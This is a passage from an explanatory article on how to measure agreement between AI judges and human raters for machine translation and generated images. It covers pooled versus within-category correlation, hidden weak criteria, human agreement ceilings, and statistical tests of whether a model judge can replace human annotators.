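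Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested these methods in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* by training a metric to predict a translation's quality from the source text alone. The metric can learn that long or difficult texts tend to be translated badly, but it can't distinguish a good translation of a text from a bad one. They added it to the 2023 ranking of metrics for Chinese-to-English translation, which also included GEMBA-MQM, a judge based on GPT-4. Metrics that did not differ significantly shared a rank.

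| Method | What it compares | What it rewards | Rank of the source-only metric | Rank of GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | All translations with one another | Spotting difficult texts as well as good translations | 4th | 7th |
| Group by source text | Translations of the same text | Choosing the best translation | 14th (last) | 1st |
| Group by system | One system's translations of different texts | Predicting where a system will do badly | 3rd | 9th |

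A metric given only the source text, not the translations, beat a GPT-4 judge under two of the three methods. The judge tied for first under the third, which compares translations of the same text. Perrella and colleagues suggest that metrics trained on human scores learn some of the same shortcuts as their source-only metric. XCOMET-Ensemble, which tied for first in the pooled ranking, correlated at 0.65 with human scores and at 0.75 with the source-only metric. They acknowledge that similar training data and designs probably contribute to the second correlation.

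The same could happen with pictures. Image generators tend to do worse on some prompts than others, so a model that read only the prompts could predict some of the variation in human scores. To check for this, a developer can give the model only the prompts and measure how much pooled correlation remains, since none of it can come from looking at the pictures.

Choosing between pooled and grouped correlation can move a metric many places up or down a ranking. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) lists the correlations of dozens of translation metrics under each method. On Chinese-to-English data from 2022, COMET-QE's correlation was 0.505 when pooled but only 0.236 when grouped by source text, and it fell from 7th place to 21st out of 31. On English-to-Chinese data from 2023, mre-score rose from 0.177 pooled to 0.487 grouped, and from 32nd place to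 10th out of 34. Its scores were apparently not comparable from one text to another, which lowers a pooled correlation but does not affect a grouped one.

Grouping by source text also has a weakness when scores are tied. If a metric gives every translation of a text the same score, the correlation for that text is undefined, and the average normally leaves it out. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a metric's finely graded scores to a few levels, and its average correlation rose by a large margin because the texts that dropped out were mostly the difficult ones. Model judges whose scores cluster on a few values may get the same advantage by accident, so an average within-category correlation should be reported with the number of categories it covers. Deutsch and colleagues recommend replacing the average correlation with pairwise accuracy that credits correctly predicted ties and covers every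 text.

### Correlating differences

Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, proposed a compromise between pooling and averaging. For each pair of translations of the same text, their method takes the difference between the metric's two scores and the difference between the two human scores. It then calculates a single Pearson correlation over the pairs from all the texts:

pairwise difference correlation = r(xᵢ − xₖ, yᵢ − yₖ)

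Here i and k are always translations of the same text, and the calculation includes each pair in both orders, so it doesn't matter which comes first. Subtracting the scores cancels out anything that raises or lowers all the scores for one text.

If every category has the same number of items, the result equals r_within from the formula above, because summing over pairs multiplies every term by the same constant. For the nine pictures, it is −1.

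The pairwise difference correlation weights categories differently from an average of separate correlations. Suppose people score three pictures for one prompt at 4.5 and a fourth at 4.4. The separate correlation for that prompt depends entirely on whether the judge also puts the fourth picture last, yet it counts as much in the average as the correlation for a prompt with one excellent picture and three failures. The pairwise difference correlation gives the 0.1 gap very little weight.

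On English-to-German translations from 2024, the source-only metric had a pooled correlation of 0.262 and ranked 13th of 26. Its pairwise difference correlation was 0, the correct result for a metric that ignores the translations. Dilanni and Deutsch also added artificial errors to human scores and measured how much each statistic fell. Random noise lowered the pooled and pairwise difference correlations less than the average of separate correlations. When all translations of a text received the same random shift, only the pooled correlation fell. The main weakness of pairwise difference correlation was its sensitivity to a single extreme score.

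### When the pooled figure is the right one

Pooling has some statistical support. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve ways of calculating a correlation, using 32 metrics and six datasets of generated text. Pooled Pearson correlations were the best at separating one metric from another, and they ranked the metrics most consistently when the researchers split the data in half. But this consistency doesn't show that pooling measures the right thing. A metric that gives lower scores to difficult texts will do so in both halves of the data, which will raise its pooled correlation in both.

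Landesberg considers pooled agreement often suitable for comparing whole systems over many prompts. This is doubtful when all the systems answer the same prompts, because a difficult prompt then lowers every system's score and cancels out of the comparison. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that a metric's value for comparing two systems depends on how well the differences between its scores for the same text correlate with the differences between human scores. The square of that correlation is roughly the share of human ratings that researchers can save by combining the metric's scores with a smaller human sample. On the Chinese-to-English data, COMET-QE and COMETKiwi had almost identical pooled correlations, at 0.505 and 0.509, but would save 3.9% and 6.7% of the ratings.

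The pooled correlation is the right measure when the task requires comparing items from different categories. A company that wants the best 1,000 pictures from a mixed archive needs a judge that can compare a portrait with a landscape, as does a company that rejects every picture below a fixed score. Perrella and colleagues point out that only pooling tests whether a metric measures quality in absolute terms. A judge that ranked pictures perfectly within each category but scored every portrait too high would select mediocre portraits over better landscapes, and a within-category correlation would not reveal the error.

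For this purpose, the test set needs the same mix of categories as the archive, because the mix determines how much the differences between categories affect the pooled correlation. The human scores must also be comparable across categories, and they may not be if different people rated each category.

In Orwig and Beaty's creativity study, people and models disagreed about whether the sketches or the AI images were better on average. Gemini 3 Flash reached a correlation of 0.68 on each collection, but pooling the two would lower it because of this disagreement. If the human scores are comparable across the collections, the pooled correlation is the relevant one for a contest open to both.

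## Kinds of picture and criteria on which judges agree less with people

Measuring agreement within each category removes the effect of differences between categories. But averaging the results into one number can still hide a category or criterion on which the judge does poorly.

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of pictures, of which 950 show photographs and 50 show labelled diagrams. A judge agrees with people on 85% of the photograph pairs and 40% of the diagram pairs. Its overall accuracy is

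0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 40% = 82.75%

A judge that reached 85% on both kinds of picture would score only 2.25 points higher overall, which is about the margin of error on 1,000 pairs. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that this judge is less accurate than a coin toss on diagrams. Even if it got every diagram pair wrong, its overall accuracy would be 80.75%.

Averaging across criteria can hide poor agreement in the same way. If a judge's final score is the average of its scores for four criteria, that score can agree fairly well with people's even when the judge's scores for one criterion are close to random.

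### Visual defects

*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) had three people and Gemini-2.5-Flash rate the same images on four criteria. The images came from 14 generators and ranged from artworks to screenshots. For a fair comparison, the study correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, and did the same for the judge. The last column shows how much higher or lower the judge scored the images than people did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

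| Criterion | Spearman's rho, one person with the others | Spearman's rho, judge with people | Judge's offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Content coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

The judge agreed with people less than people agreed with one another on only one criterion, artifacts, which are visual defects such as garbled text, warped edges and extra limbs. The judge's lowest correlation with people was for coherence, but people agreed with one another even less on that criterion. A developer who saw only the judge's correlations would therefore have picked coherence, instead of artifacts, as the criterion on which the judge did worse than people.

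On artifacts, the judge nearly matched people, reaching 0.75 against their 0.76 on a measure based on how many pairs of images are in the same order. Its leniency is more worrying. It scored images about a quarter of a point too high for artifacts on the original five-point scale, and Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues report that it was lenient about unreadable text and misaligned layouts. It scored the other criteria too low, so the errors almost cancel out overall. If the judge is lenient because it overlooks defects, it will favour the generators that produce the most defects, since images without defects get no such boost.

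Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, found a much larger failure in models from 2024. They rendered images of a 3D human body, with joints outside the normal human range in half of them, and asked a human evaluator and the models whether each body was anatomically correct. The human was right 78.2% of the time. GPT-4o was right 51.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, which is about the same as guessing. The models often called energetic but possible poses, such as kicking a ball, distorted. The best model the researchers trained for the task reached only 57.6%.

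GPT-4o looked better on anatomy in the study's other test, where more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images on six attributes and overall. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.40 for anatomy, the third highest of the six attributes. The two tests used very different images, which may partly explain the difference. But pictures with bad anatomy also tend to have other defects, so a judge can agree with people about anatomy by responding to general quality. A respectable correlation on one criterion is therefore weak evidence that the judge can assess it.

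### Memorability, humour and interest

In *From Pixels to Feelings*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 13 multimodal models to score images for four subjective qualities, using 120 test images per quality. The table summarises the models' Spearman correlations with the reference scores, next to those of smaller models built for each quality.

| Quality | Lowest of 13 | Average | Highest of 13 | Specialised model |
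|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.60 | Supplied the reference scores |
| Funniness | −0.15 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Emotional tone | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Memorability | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The researchers emphasise that the average correlation for the first three qualities is below 0.5, but that average includes several small, older models. GPT-5 reached 0.73 on funniness and Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 0.73 on emotional tone, and both beat the specialised models.

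The aesthetics row is weak evidence of how well models agree with people, because its reference scores came from another model, the LAION aesthetic predictor. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score of 0.20 measures how closely it agrees with that predictor.

Memorability is a more convincing weakness because none of the 13 models had a correlation significantly above zero, which with 120 images requires more than about 0.18. The specialised model reached 0.50, so the images do contain usable information. When Chen, Han and colleagues trained three models on 800 further images, one correlation rose to 0.17 and the other two fell.

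One possible reason is that the models rated how attractive or striking a picture was, while the reference scores came from a memory game that measured which pictures people remembered. People remember faces and central objects better than landscapes. The benchmark did not test whether people can predict these scores.

*Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) suggests that attractive photographs are often not the memorable ones. Abdullahu and Grabner formed 2,500 pairs from 1,000 Flickr photographs and asked five people per pair which picture was more interesting. On pairs where at least four agreed, a model built to predict memorability scored the more interesting picture higher only 35.5% of the time, while a model built to predict aesthetic quality did so 68.3% of the time.

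Abdullahu and Grabner set out mainly to compare GPT-4o with people. In the first test, on single pictures, GPT-4o agreed with people 92.9% of the time about whether a picture was interesting, but only because both said yes to almost everything. In the second test, GPT-4o compared pairs of pictures and saw each pair in both orders. It chose whichever picture came second on 36% of the pairs, and the researchers excluded those pairs.

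On the remaining 1,599 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of people 66.2% of the time. Agreement was 73.8% where at least four of the five people chose the same picture, and 56.5% where they split three to two. In a three-to-two split, only 60% of the people are in the majority, so the 56.5% is not much evidence against the judge. Counting the dropped pairs would probably have lowered the 66.2%, since a judge that always picks the second picture is right about half the time.

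### One overall impression or several criteria

Many judges give a separate score for each criterion, but these scores are useful only if the judge assesses the criteria separately. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models do this by showing them pairs of written answers about images and asking which answer was better on one criterion at a time. In 69% of the open-ended tasks, people preferred one answer on some criteria and the other answer on others.

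These are the accuracies of three of the best judges on the open-ended tasks:

| Criterion | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 68.1% | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| Use of visible details | 71.9% | 69.6% | 74.6% |
| No invented details | 65.8% | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Expressiveness | 76.2% | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| Clarity | 65.9% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Average | 69.6% | 68.5% | 69.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 have almost the same average accuracy, but GPT-4o was about 18 points more accurate on expressiveness and 10 points less accurate on invented details. With about 200 human judgments per criterion, the first gap is too large to be chance, while the second is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. All these accuracies are probably lower than they would be in normal use, because the researchers kept only pairs on which three strong judges had not all agreed.

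Xiong and colleagues highlight that o4-mini got every criterion right on only 32.8% of the open-ended tasks. That is about what you would expect from its average accuracy of 69.7%. The tasks averaged 3.3 criteria each, and a judge with that accuracy and independent errors would get them all right about 30% of the time.

When people preferred different answers on two criteria, o4-mini got both right 43.1% of the time, compared with about 49% if its errors had been independent. UnifiedReward-7B, which its developers trained on overall preferences, did far worse. It picked different winners for two conflicting criteria only 16.5% of the time, compared with 36.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. UnifiedReward-7B apparently judged overall quality whichever criterion the prompt named.

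The image comparisons by Parthasarathy and colleagues showed the opposite pattern. People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the picture contained the requested objects. GPT-4o's ratings of the attributes hardly correlated with one another, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings correlated strongly with whether the objects were there. The judges therefore seem to have weighed the attributes differently from people in their overall ratings. This would matter little when one picture is better in every way, but it could reverse the verdict when a beautiful picture lacks an object the prompt asked for.

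GPT-4o's weak correlations between attributes may not be a fault. The same person gave all seven ratings for a pair, so someone who liked a picture may have rated it higher on everything. A judge that rates each attribute separately could be following the instructions more closely than the human raters did.

Some tests cannot show whether a judge agrees with people less on one criterion than on another. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on more than 130,000 images labelled by professionals with art degrees. The judge scores 56 details of a picture and combines the scores into five broad criteria. Senior experts rated the work of 18 image generators on the same five criteria, which gave a human ranking for each. With Chinese prompts, the rho between the judge's rankings and the experts' was 0.89 for quality, aesthetics and prompt alignment, and 0.92 for real-world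 fidelity and creative generation.

The experts ranked the generators in nearly the same order on all five criteria. Calculated from the published scores, their rankings for quality and creative generation have a rho of 0.99. The judge's quality ranking matches the experts' creativity ranking slightly better (0.91) than their quality ranking (0.89). The correlations therefore show that the judge ranks generators well overall, but not that it can tell one criterion from another, such as creativity from quality. Testing that would require generators, or single pictures, that are strong on one criterion and weak on another.

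### Is a low figure a real weakness?

Splitting a test into categories leaves fewer pictures in each, which makes each category's result noisier. Suppose a judge's true correlation with people is 0.70 in every category, and the test has 20 categories of 30 pictures. The measured correlation in any one category could easily be from 0.45 to 0.85. Across all 20, the lowest would typically be about 0.47 and the highest about 0.84, and there is a 64% chance that at least one would fall below 0.50. A table of these results would seem to show strengths and weaknesses that the judge doesn't have.

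Even 120 images per category leave a lot of uncertainty. Chen, Han and colleagues report two sets of results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training. Its correlation was 0.53 and 0.40 for aesthetics, and 0.54 and 0.64 for emotional tone. The prompts may have differed, but a difference of 0.1 between two qualities in this benchmark is still too small to interpret.

Abdullahu and Grabner sorted their photographs into 18 groups by content. Agreement between GPT-4o and people averaged about 75%, ranging from 94% for trains and stations to 40% for a group of stage performers. They don't report how many pictures each group contained. If each had only ten, one or two of the 18 groups would fall to 50% or lower by chance, even if the true agreement was 75% in every group.

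Two results suggest that the weakness on stage performers may be real. A second group of performers had the next lowest agreement, at 47%, and two groups with the same subject are less likely to be at the bottom by chance. In rankings derived from each side's choices, GPT-4o also ranked the performers as more interesting than people did, with an average rank of 163 against 207 (lower is more interesting). Testing the judge on new pictures of performers could confirm the weakness. If the low figure was mostly luck, agreement on those pictures should be closer to the average.

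Some correlations may be low because the images in the category vary little in quality. In all six *ImagenWorld* tasks, the judge's correlation with people was lowest, or tied for lowest, on images from GPT-Image-1, ranging from 0.39 to 0.58. GPT-Image-1 was the best generator in every task, and people's scores for its images varied the least. The low correlations still matter to anyone who wants to use the judge to pick the best of its images. But strong generators don't always have low correlations. For the interface images in *GUI-GenBench*, the correlation was 0.99 for Nano Banana Pro, one of the two strongest of the five generators, and at least 0.96 for the others.

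Disagreement among people explains some of the remaining low figures. Xiong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the accuracy of the best proprietary judge on each of nine criteria and how well the human annotators had agreed on it. They left out a tenth, efficiency, because it depends largely on the length of the answer. Nine criteria are a small sample, but the result fits *ImagenWorld*, where both the judge and the people had their lowest correlations on coherence.

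The human ranking used for comparison must also be specific to the category. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues reported correlations of 0.87 for basic edits, 0.80 for reasoning and 0.50 for combined pictures, but they calculated all three against one overall LMArena leaderboard rather than a separate human ranking for each kind of edit. A judge could therefore rank the editors perfectly at combining pictures and still get a low correlation if the best editors for that task were not the best overall. It could also get a high correlation for all three kinds of edit by ignoring the task and ranking the editors by general quality.

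Much of the drop to 0.50 comes from one editor, GPT Image 1, which the judge ranked second at combining pictures and LMArena ranked ninth overall. Without it, the correlation is 0.79. Only nine editors appear in both rankings for this task, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.50 runs from about −0.25 to 0.87. People might also rank GPT Image 1 second if they voted only on combined pictures, in which case the judge would be right. The judge's accuracy against direct human choices is a better test, and it was nearly as high for combined pictures as for basic edits.

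## How far people agree with one another, and tests of replacement

Sometimes a judge agrees poorly with people because people disagree with one another. If two people often give the same picture different scores, no judge can match both. The human ceiling is the highest agreement a judge could reach given that disagreement. A correlation of 0.70 may be close to the ceiling on one task and well below it on another.

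### Calculating the ceiling

The calculation starts from reliability, which runs from 0 for ratings that are pure noise to 1 for ratings with no noise. A single rater's reliability is the correlation between the ratings that two people from the same pool give to the same items.

Noise in either set of ratings lowers the correlation between them. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

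observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × reliability of the human ratings)

The true correlation between a judge and people is the correlation their ratings would have without noise. For people, removing the noise means averaging the ratings of an unlimited number of them. A perfect judge has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, so if a single rater's reliability is 0.6, the judge's correlation with that rater is √0.6, or about 0.77.

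Averaging several people's ratings removes some of the noise. If each rater has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

reliability of the mean = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.6 and five raters, the reliability of their mean is 3/3.4, or 0.88. A perfect judge would correlate with that mean at √0.88, or about 0.94. The last column of the table shows how well one more person from the same pool would do.

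| Raters in the mean | Reliability of the mean | Perfect judge | One more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

A good judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another. But the table also shows that a mediocre judge can easily appear to do so. A judge that has a correlation of 0.70 with the mean of five raters seems to beat the correlation of 0.60 between two raters, yet one more person would have a correlation of 0.73 with that same mean.

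When people choose between two pictures, a judge can agree with a random person more often than two random people agree with each other. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair. Two people chosen at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 70% of the time, which is the highest rate any judge can reach against single votes.

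Both formulas assume that the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters share a bias, such as a dislike of dark pictures, the formulas treat it as part of the true score.

### Comparing judges with averages and people with individuals

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how much a language model's correlation with human scores rises when those scores are averaged. Five models scored 1,182 written answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, and three people scored each answer. On task quality, a criterion that raters could check against explicit requirements, the average correlation was 0.418 between a model and one person and 0.474 between two people. When the models were compared with the mean of the three people's scores, their correlation rose to 0.519, above the figure for two people.

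The formulas predict this rise. If one rater has a reliability of 0.474, the mean of three has a reliability of 0.73, so the judges' correlation should grow by a factor of √(0.73/0.474), or 1.24, from 0.418 to 0.519. A fourth person's ratings would have correlated at about 0.59 with the mean of three, so the judges still did worse than a person would have.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the judge and a held-out person with the same average, a fairer comparison that Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues used for generated images. The judges reached about 0.49 and the held-out people about 0.55.

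Averages also complicate the results of *GENFIG1* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for drawing the main illustration of a scientific paper. Nine researchers ranked illustrations for 106 papers, with two or three of them ranking each paper's set of six. Five illustrations in each set were made by AI and one by the paper's own authors. Agreement between two researchers was moderate, with a Kendall's tau of 0.50 and a Spearman's rho of 0.60. GPT-4.1 scored the same illustrations on six criteria, and its scores for information density matched the human rankings best, with a tau of 0.71 and a rho of 0.79.

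The judge's figures compare it with the averaged human rankings. Going by the table above, which is only approximate for ranks, one more researcher would have reached a rho of 0.67 to 0.70 against those averages. The judge's 0.79 is still higher, so its advantage is probably real but about half as large as it first appears. The scores for clarity and interestingness both reached 0.77, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best criterion, although legibility was an exception at 0.35.

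In *VIF-Bench*, the GPT-5 judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.78, and the correlation between human raters was 0.80. If GPT-5 was compared with a single rater, it did about as well as another person. It did clearly worse if it was compared with the mean of three raters, because another person would have reached 0.86. With only 168 images, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's correlation is about 0.71 to 0.83, which includes the correlations of the benchmark's two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.74) and Qwen3-VL (0.73).

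### Agreement among judges

When human ratings are scarce, it is tempting to use several judges and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by comparing three correlations on each criterion, always between one rater and another:

| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
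| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, which the study treats as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less.

Random error can't explain this gap. If judges and people responded to the same qualities and differed only in random error, the correlation between a judge and a person for linguistic acceptability would be √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.36, by the attenuation formula. The actual correlation was 0.21, so the true correlation between the judges' consensus and the human consensus is about 0.58. By the same calculation, it is 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. The judges must share preferences that people don't have, or overlook something that people notice.

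Adding more judges closed the gap only on task quality, where the average of two judges matched the human raters slightly better than a held-out person did. On the two subjective criteria, the researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would do slightly worse than one person. Converted to correlations, the estimates are about 0.40 for the judges and 0.43 for the person on linguistic acceptability, and 0.43 and 0.44 on hallucinations. A large panel of judges might therefore be nearly as good as one human rater, but a second human rater would add more than further judges would.

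The gap between judge–judge and judge–human correlations also varied by language. It was 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. Some of that variation is probably noise, because some languages had as few as 60 answers.

### Items on which people disagree

A single figure for human agreement combines items that everyone labels the same way and items that split people. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. In MNLI, one of the datasets it uses, five people labelled each of about 10,000 items according to whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each item 20 times, and the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to compare its most common answer with the human majority.

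| Human labels | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems slightly better than a person. But on 11% of the items where all five people agreed, it gave a different answer. On SNLI, a similar dataset, it did so on 20%.

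The human column makes the contrast look larger than it is. Alpha among people is 1.00 in the second row because Elangovan and colleagues selected items on which everyone agreed, and it is low in the last two rows because they selected items on which people disagreed. A sixth person would be a fairer comparison for the judge, since that person would also sometimes contradict five unanimous labels. The judge's advantage on contested items also comes partly from comparing the judge with the majority but people with other individuals. The judge's error rate on unanimous items is still useful, because the human standard for those items is in little doubt.

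The researchers also used a random labeller to show why contested items make weak judges look good. In a simple case, two people and a coin each answer yes or no for every picture. The coin matches either person half the time. If the two people agree on 90% of the pictures, the coin is clearly worse than a person. If they agree on only 50%, the coin looks as good as a person, although its answers carry no information. A test made up mainly of difficult pictures can therefore make a weak judge look as good as a person.

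### How stable a human ranking is

Disagreement between people also makes human rankings of systems uncertain, even with many votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two systems, removed the most influential ones, and recalculated the Bradley–Terry ratings to confirm the change. On historical data from Chatbot Arena, removing about two of more than 50,000 votes (0.003%) changed which language model came first.

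These were the two most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The result mainly shows how close the top two models were. If two equally good models meet 1,000 times, chance alone typically moves the number of wins by about 16. A lead that depends on two votes is therefore effectively a tie, and a judge that ranks the two models in the opposite order isn't clearly wrong.

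Huang and colleagues found that rankings from model judges were about as fragile as rankings from human votes. MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written prompts, was more stable than Chatbot Arena.

### The alternative annotator test

A ceiling shows how good a judge could be, but not whether the judge is good enough to replace people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to that question. The test needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 items that they and the judge have all labelled.

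The test sets one person aside. For each item, it calculates the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside. The judge or the person wins the item by having the higher share, and both win if the shares are equal. For numerical scores, the test uses the distance from the other people's scores instead.

The test then compares the two win rates. Because the judge is cheaper than the person, its win rate only has to be significantly above the person's win rate minus a margin, which is 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts. The test repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

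Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than the person on 12, the person does better on 18, and they tie on 70. Counting ties as wins for both, the judge's win rate is 82% and the person's is 88%, a difference of 0.06. With the crowd-worker margin of 0.10, the judge fails against this person because the difference is too close to the margin to be conclusive (p = 0.23). With the margin for experts, the judge clearly passes (p = 0.006). The choice of margin can therefore decide the outcome, and the most lenient margin applies where human judgment is most expensive.

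The main strength of the test is that it holds the judge and the person to the same standard, so averaging can't make the judge look better than it is. Calderon and colleagues applied it to six models from 2024 and ten datasets, including two that combine images and text. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of four prompting methods. This result is encouraging, but the criterion is lenient because a pass by any one of up to 24 combinations of model and prompting method was enough for a dataset to count.

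### Replacing one label in a panel

The alternative annotator test requires each person to label many of the same items, but in crowdsourced data each person often judges only a few pictures. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that works without a record of who gave which label. Of the paper's 20 datasets, 11 were unsuitable for the earlier tests.

AltRA-Test builds many random panels from the existing labels. In each round, it draws a sample of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each one. It then makes a copy of the panel in which the judge's label replaces one of the three. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement in the human panel (αₕ) and in the mixed panel (αₘ). The judge may lower the agreement by a margin that depends on how much people disagree:

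margin = 0.1 × (1 − αₕ)

After 300 rounds, the judge passes if αₘ − αₕ + margin is above zero in about 95% of them.

If alpha among people is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56. If alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. Replacing one of three labels affects two of the panel's three pairs, so the permitted 10% rise in the panel's disagreement lets the judge disagree with people about 15% more than they disagree with one another.

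Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data with known labels. With 200 items, it passed 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the better judges. They also tried it on CIFAR-10H, a real dataset with known answers in which people sort small photographs into ten categories. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

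They then tested 18 models as judges on the 20 datasets, pairing each dataset only with models that could handle its kind of input, which gave 201 pairs. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 pairs passed (35%). When each judge could use its best prompting method on each dataset, 95 passed (47%). The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because trying up to five methods on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. A developer can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another.

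The outcome depended heavily on the task. These are the results for images and video with the step-by-step prompt:

| Dataset | What people labelled | Alpha among people | Highest alpha with a judge in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Objects in photographs | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Flickr8k | Captions for photographs | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| FER+ | Facial expressions | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| T2I-DPO | Preferences between generated outputs | 0.12 | 0.15 |
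| Vibe-Arena | Preferences between generated outputs | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| T2V-Preference | Preferences between generated videos | 0.04 | 0.08 |

No judge passed the test on Flickr8k, where the best mixed panel reached 0.85 but needed about 0.857. Agreement there was high, but people agreed with one another even more.

The three preference datasets most closely resemble the task of ranking image and video generators, but people hardly agreed with one another on them, so passing the test there means little. By the margin formula, a judge that guesses at random could be acceptable when alpha among people is below about 0.13, and in the simulations random judges started to pass at about 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2.

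Single votes are a poor standard when alpha is low, but a human ranking is still possible. If one person's reliability is 0.12, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.8 for the mean of about 30 people's votes. A developer could collect that many votes on a smaller number of pairs and compare the judge with the averages, or spread the votes over many pairs and compare only the resulting rankings of systems.

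### Matching the human range

*Judge's Verdict* tests whether a language model acting as a judge would stand out in a group of human raters. Three experts scored 1,994 written answers as wrong, partly right or right, and 54 models scored the same answers. Each model had to pass two steps.

The first step required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the mean of the three experts, and 36 of the 54 judges passed. This threshold is lower than what another expert would have reached. The experts agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.79, which by the formulas above implies a correlation of about 0.85 between a fourth expert and the mean of the three. Only 13 of the judges reached that level.

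The second step used Cohen's kappa, which also penalises a judge for being too harsh or too lenient. Kappa between two experts averaged 0.801. For each judge, the study calculated a z-score: the judge's average kappa minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human kappas. It called the 23 judges within one standard deviation "human-like" and the four above that range "super-consistent". The remaining nine failed, including GPT-4o, which passed the first step with a correlation of 0.818 but had a kappa of only 0.728.

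With a cutoff of one standard deviation, 27 judges passed, but 33 would have passed with a cutoff of 1.96. The z-scores also rest on just three experts, and the study recalculated the human average for each group of three experts and a judge. As a result, one version of Qwen passed with a kappa of 0.753, while one version of Mixtral failed with 0.754. The kappas are therefore a better guide than the categories.

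It is unclear whether being super-consistent is a good sign. The best judge's kappa was 0.813, barely above the 0.801 between humans, and a judge that is less noisy than a person should agree with individual people more than they agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* points out that a judge could also get this result by following the majority and ignoring legitimate minority views.

### Minority views

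Suppose 80% of viewers always prefer one style of picture and 20% always prefer another. Two random viewers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always follows the majority agrees with a random viewer 80% of the time, so it scores higher than a person would, even though it disagrees with every minority viewer on every pair.

Tests of replacement don't detect this problem. When the alternative annotator test sets aside a viewer from the minority, it compares that viewer and the judge with a group drawn mostly from the majority. The judge easily scores higher because the viewer's taste differs from the group's. AltRA-Test behaved similarly in simulations with two groups of raters. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed, while judges that followed the smaller one rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

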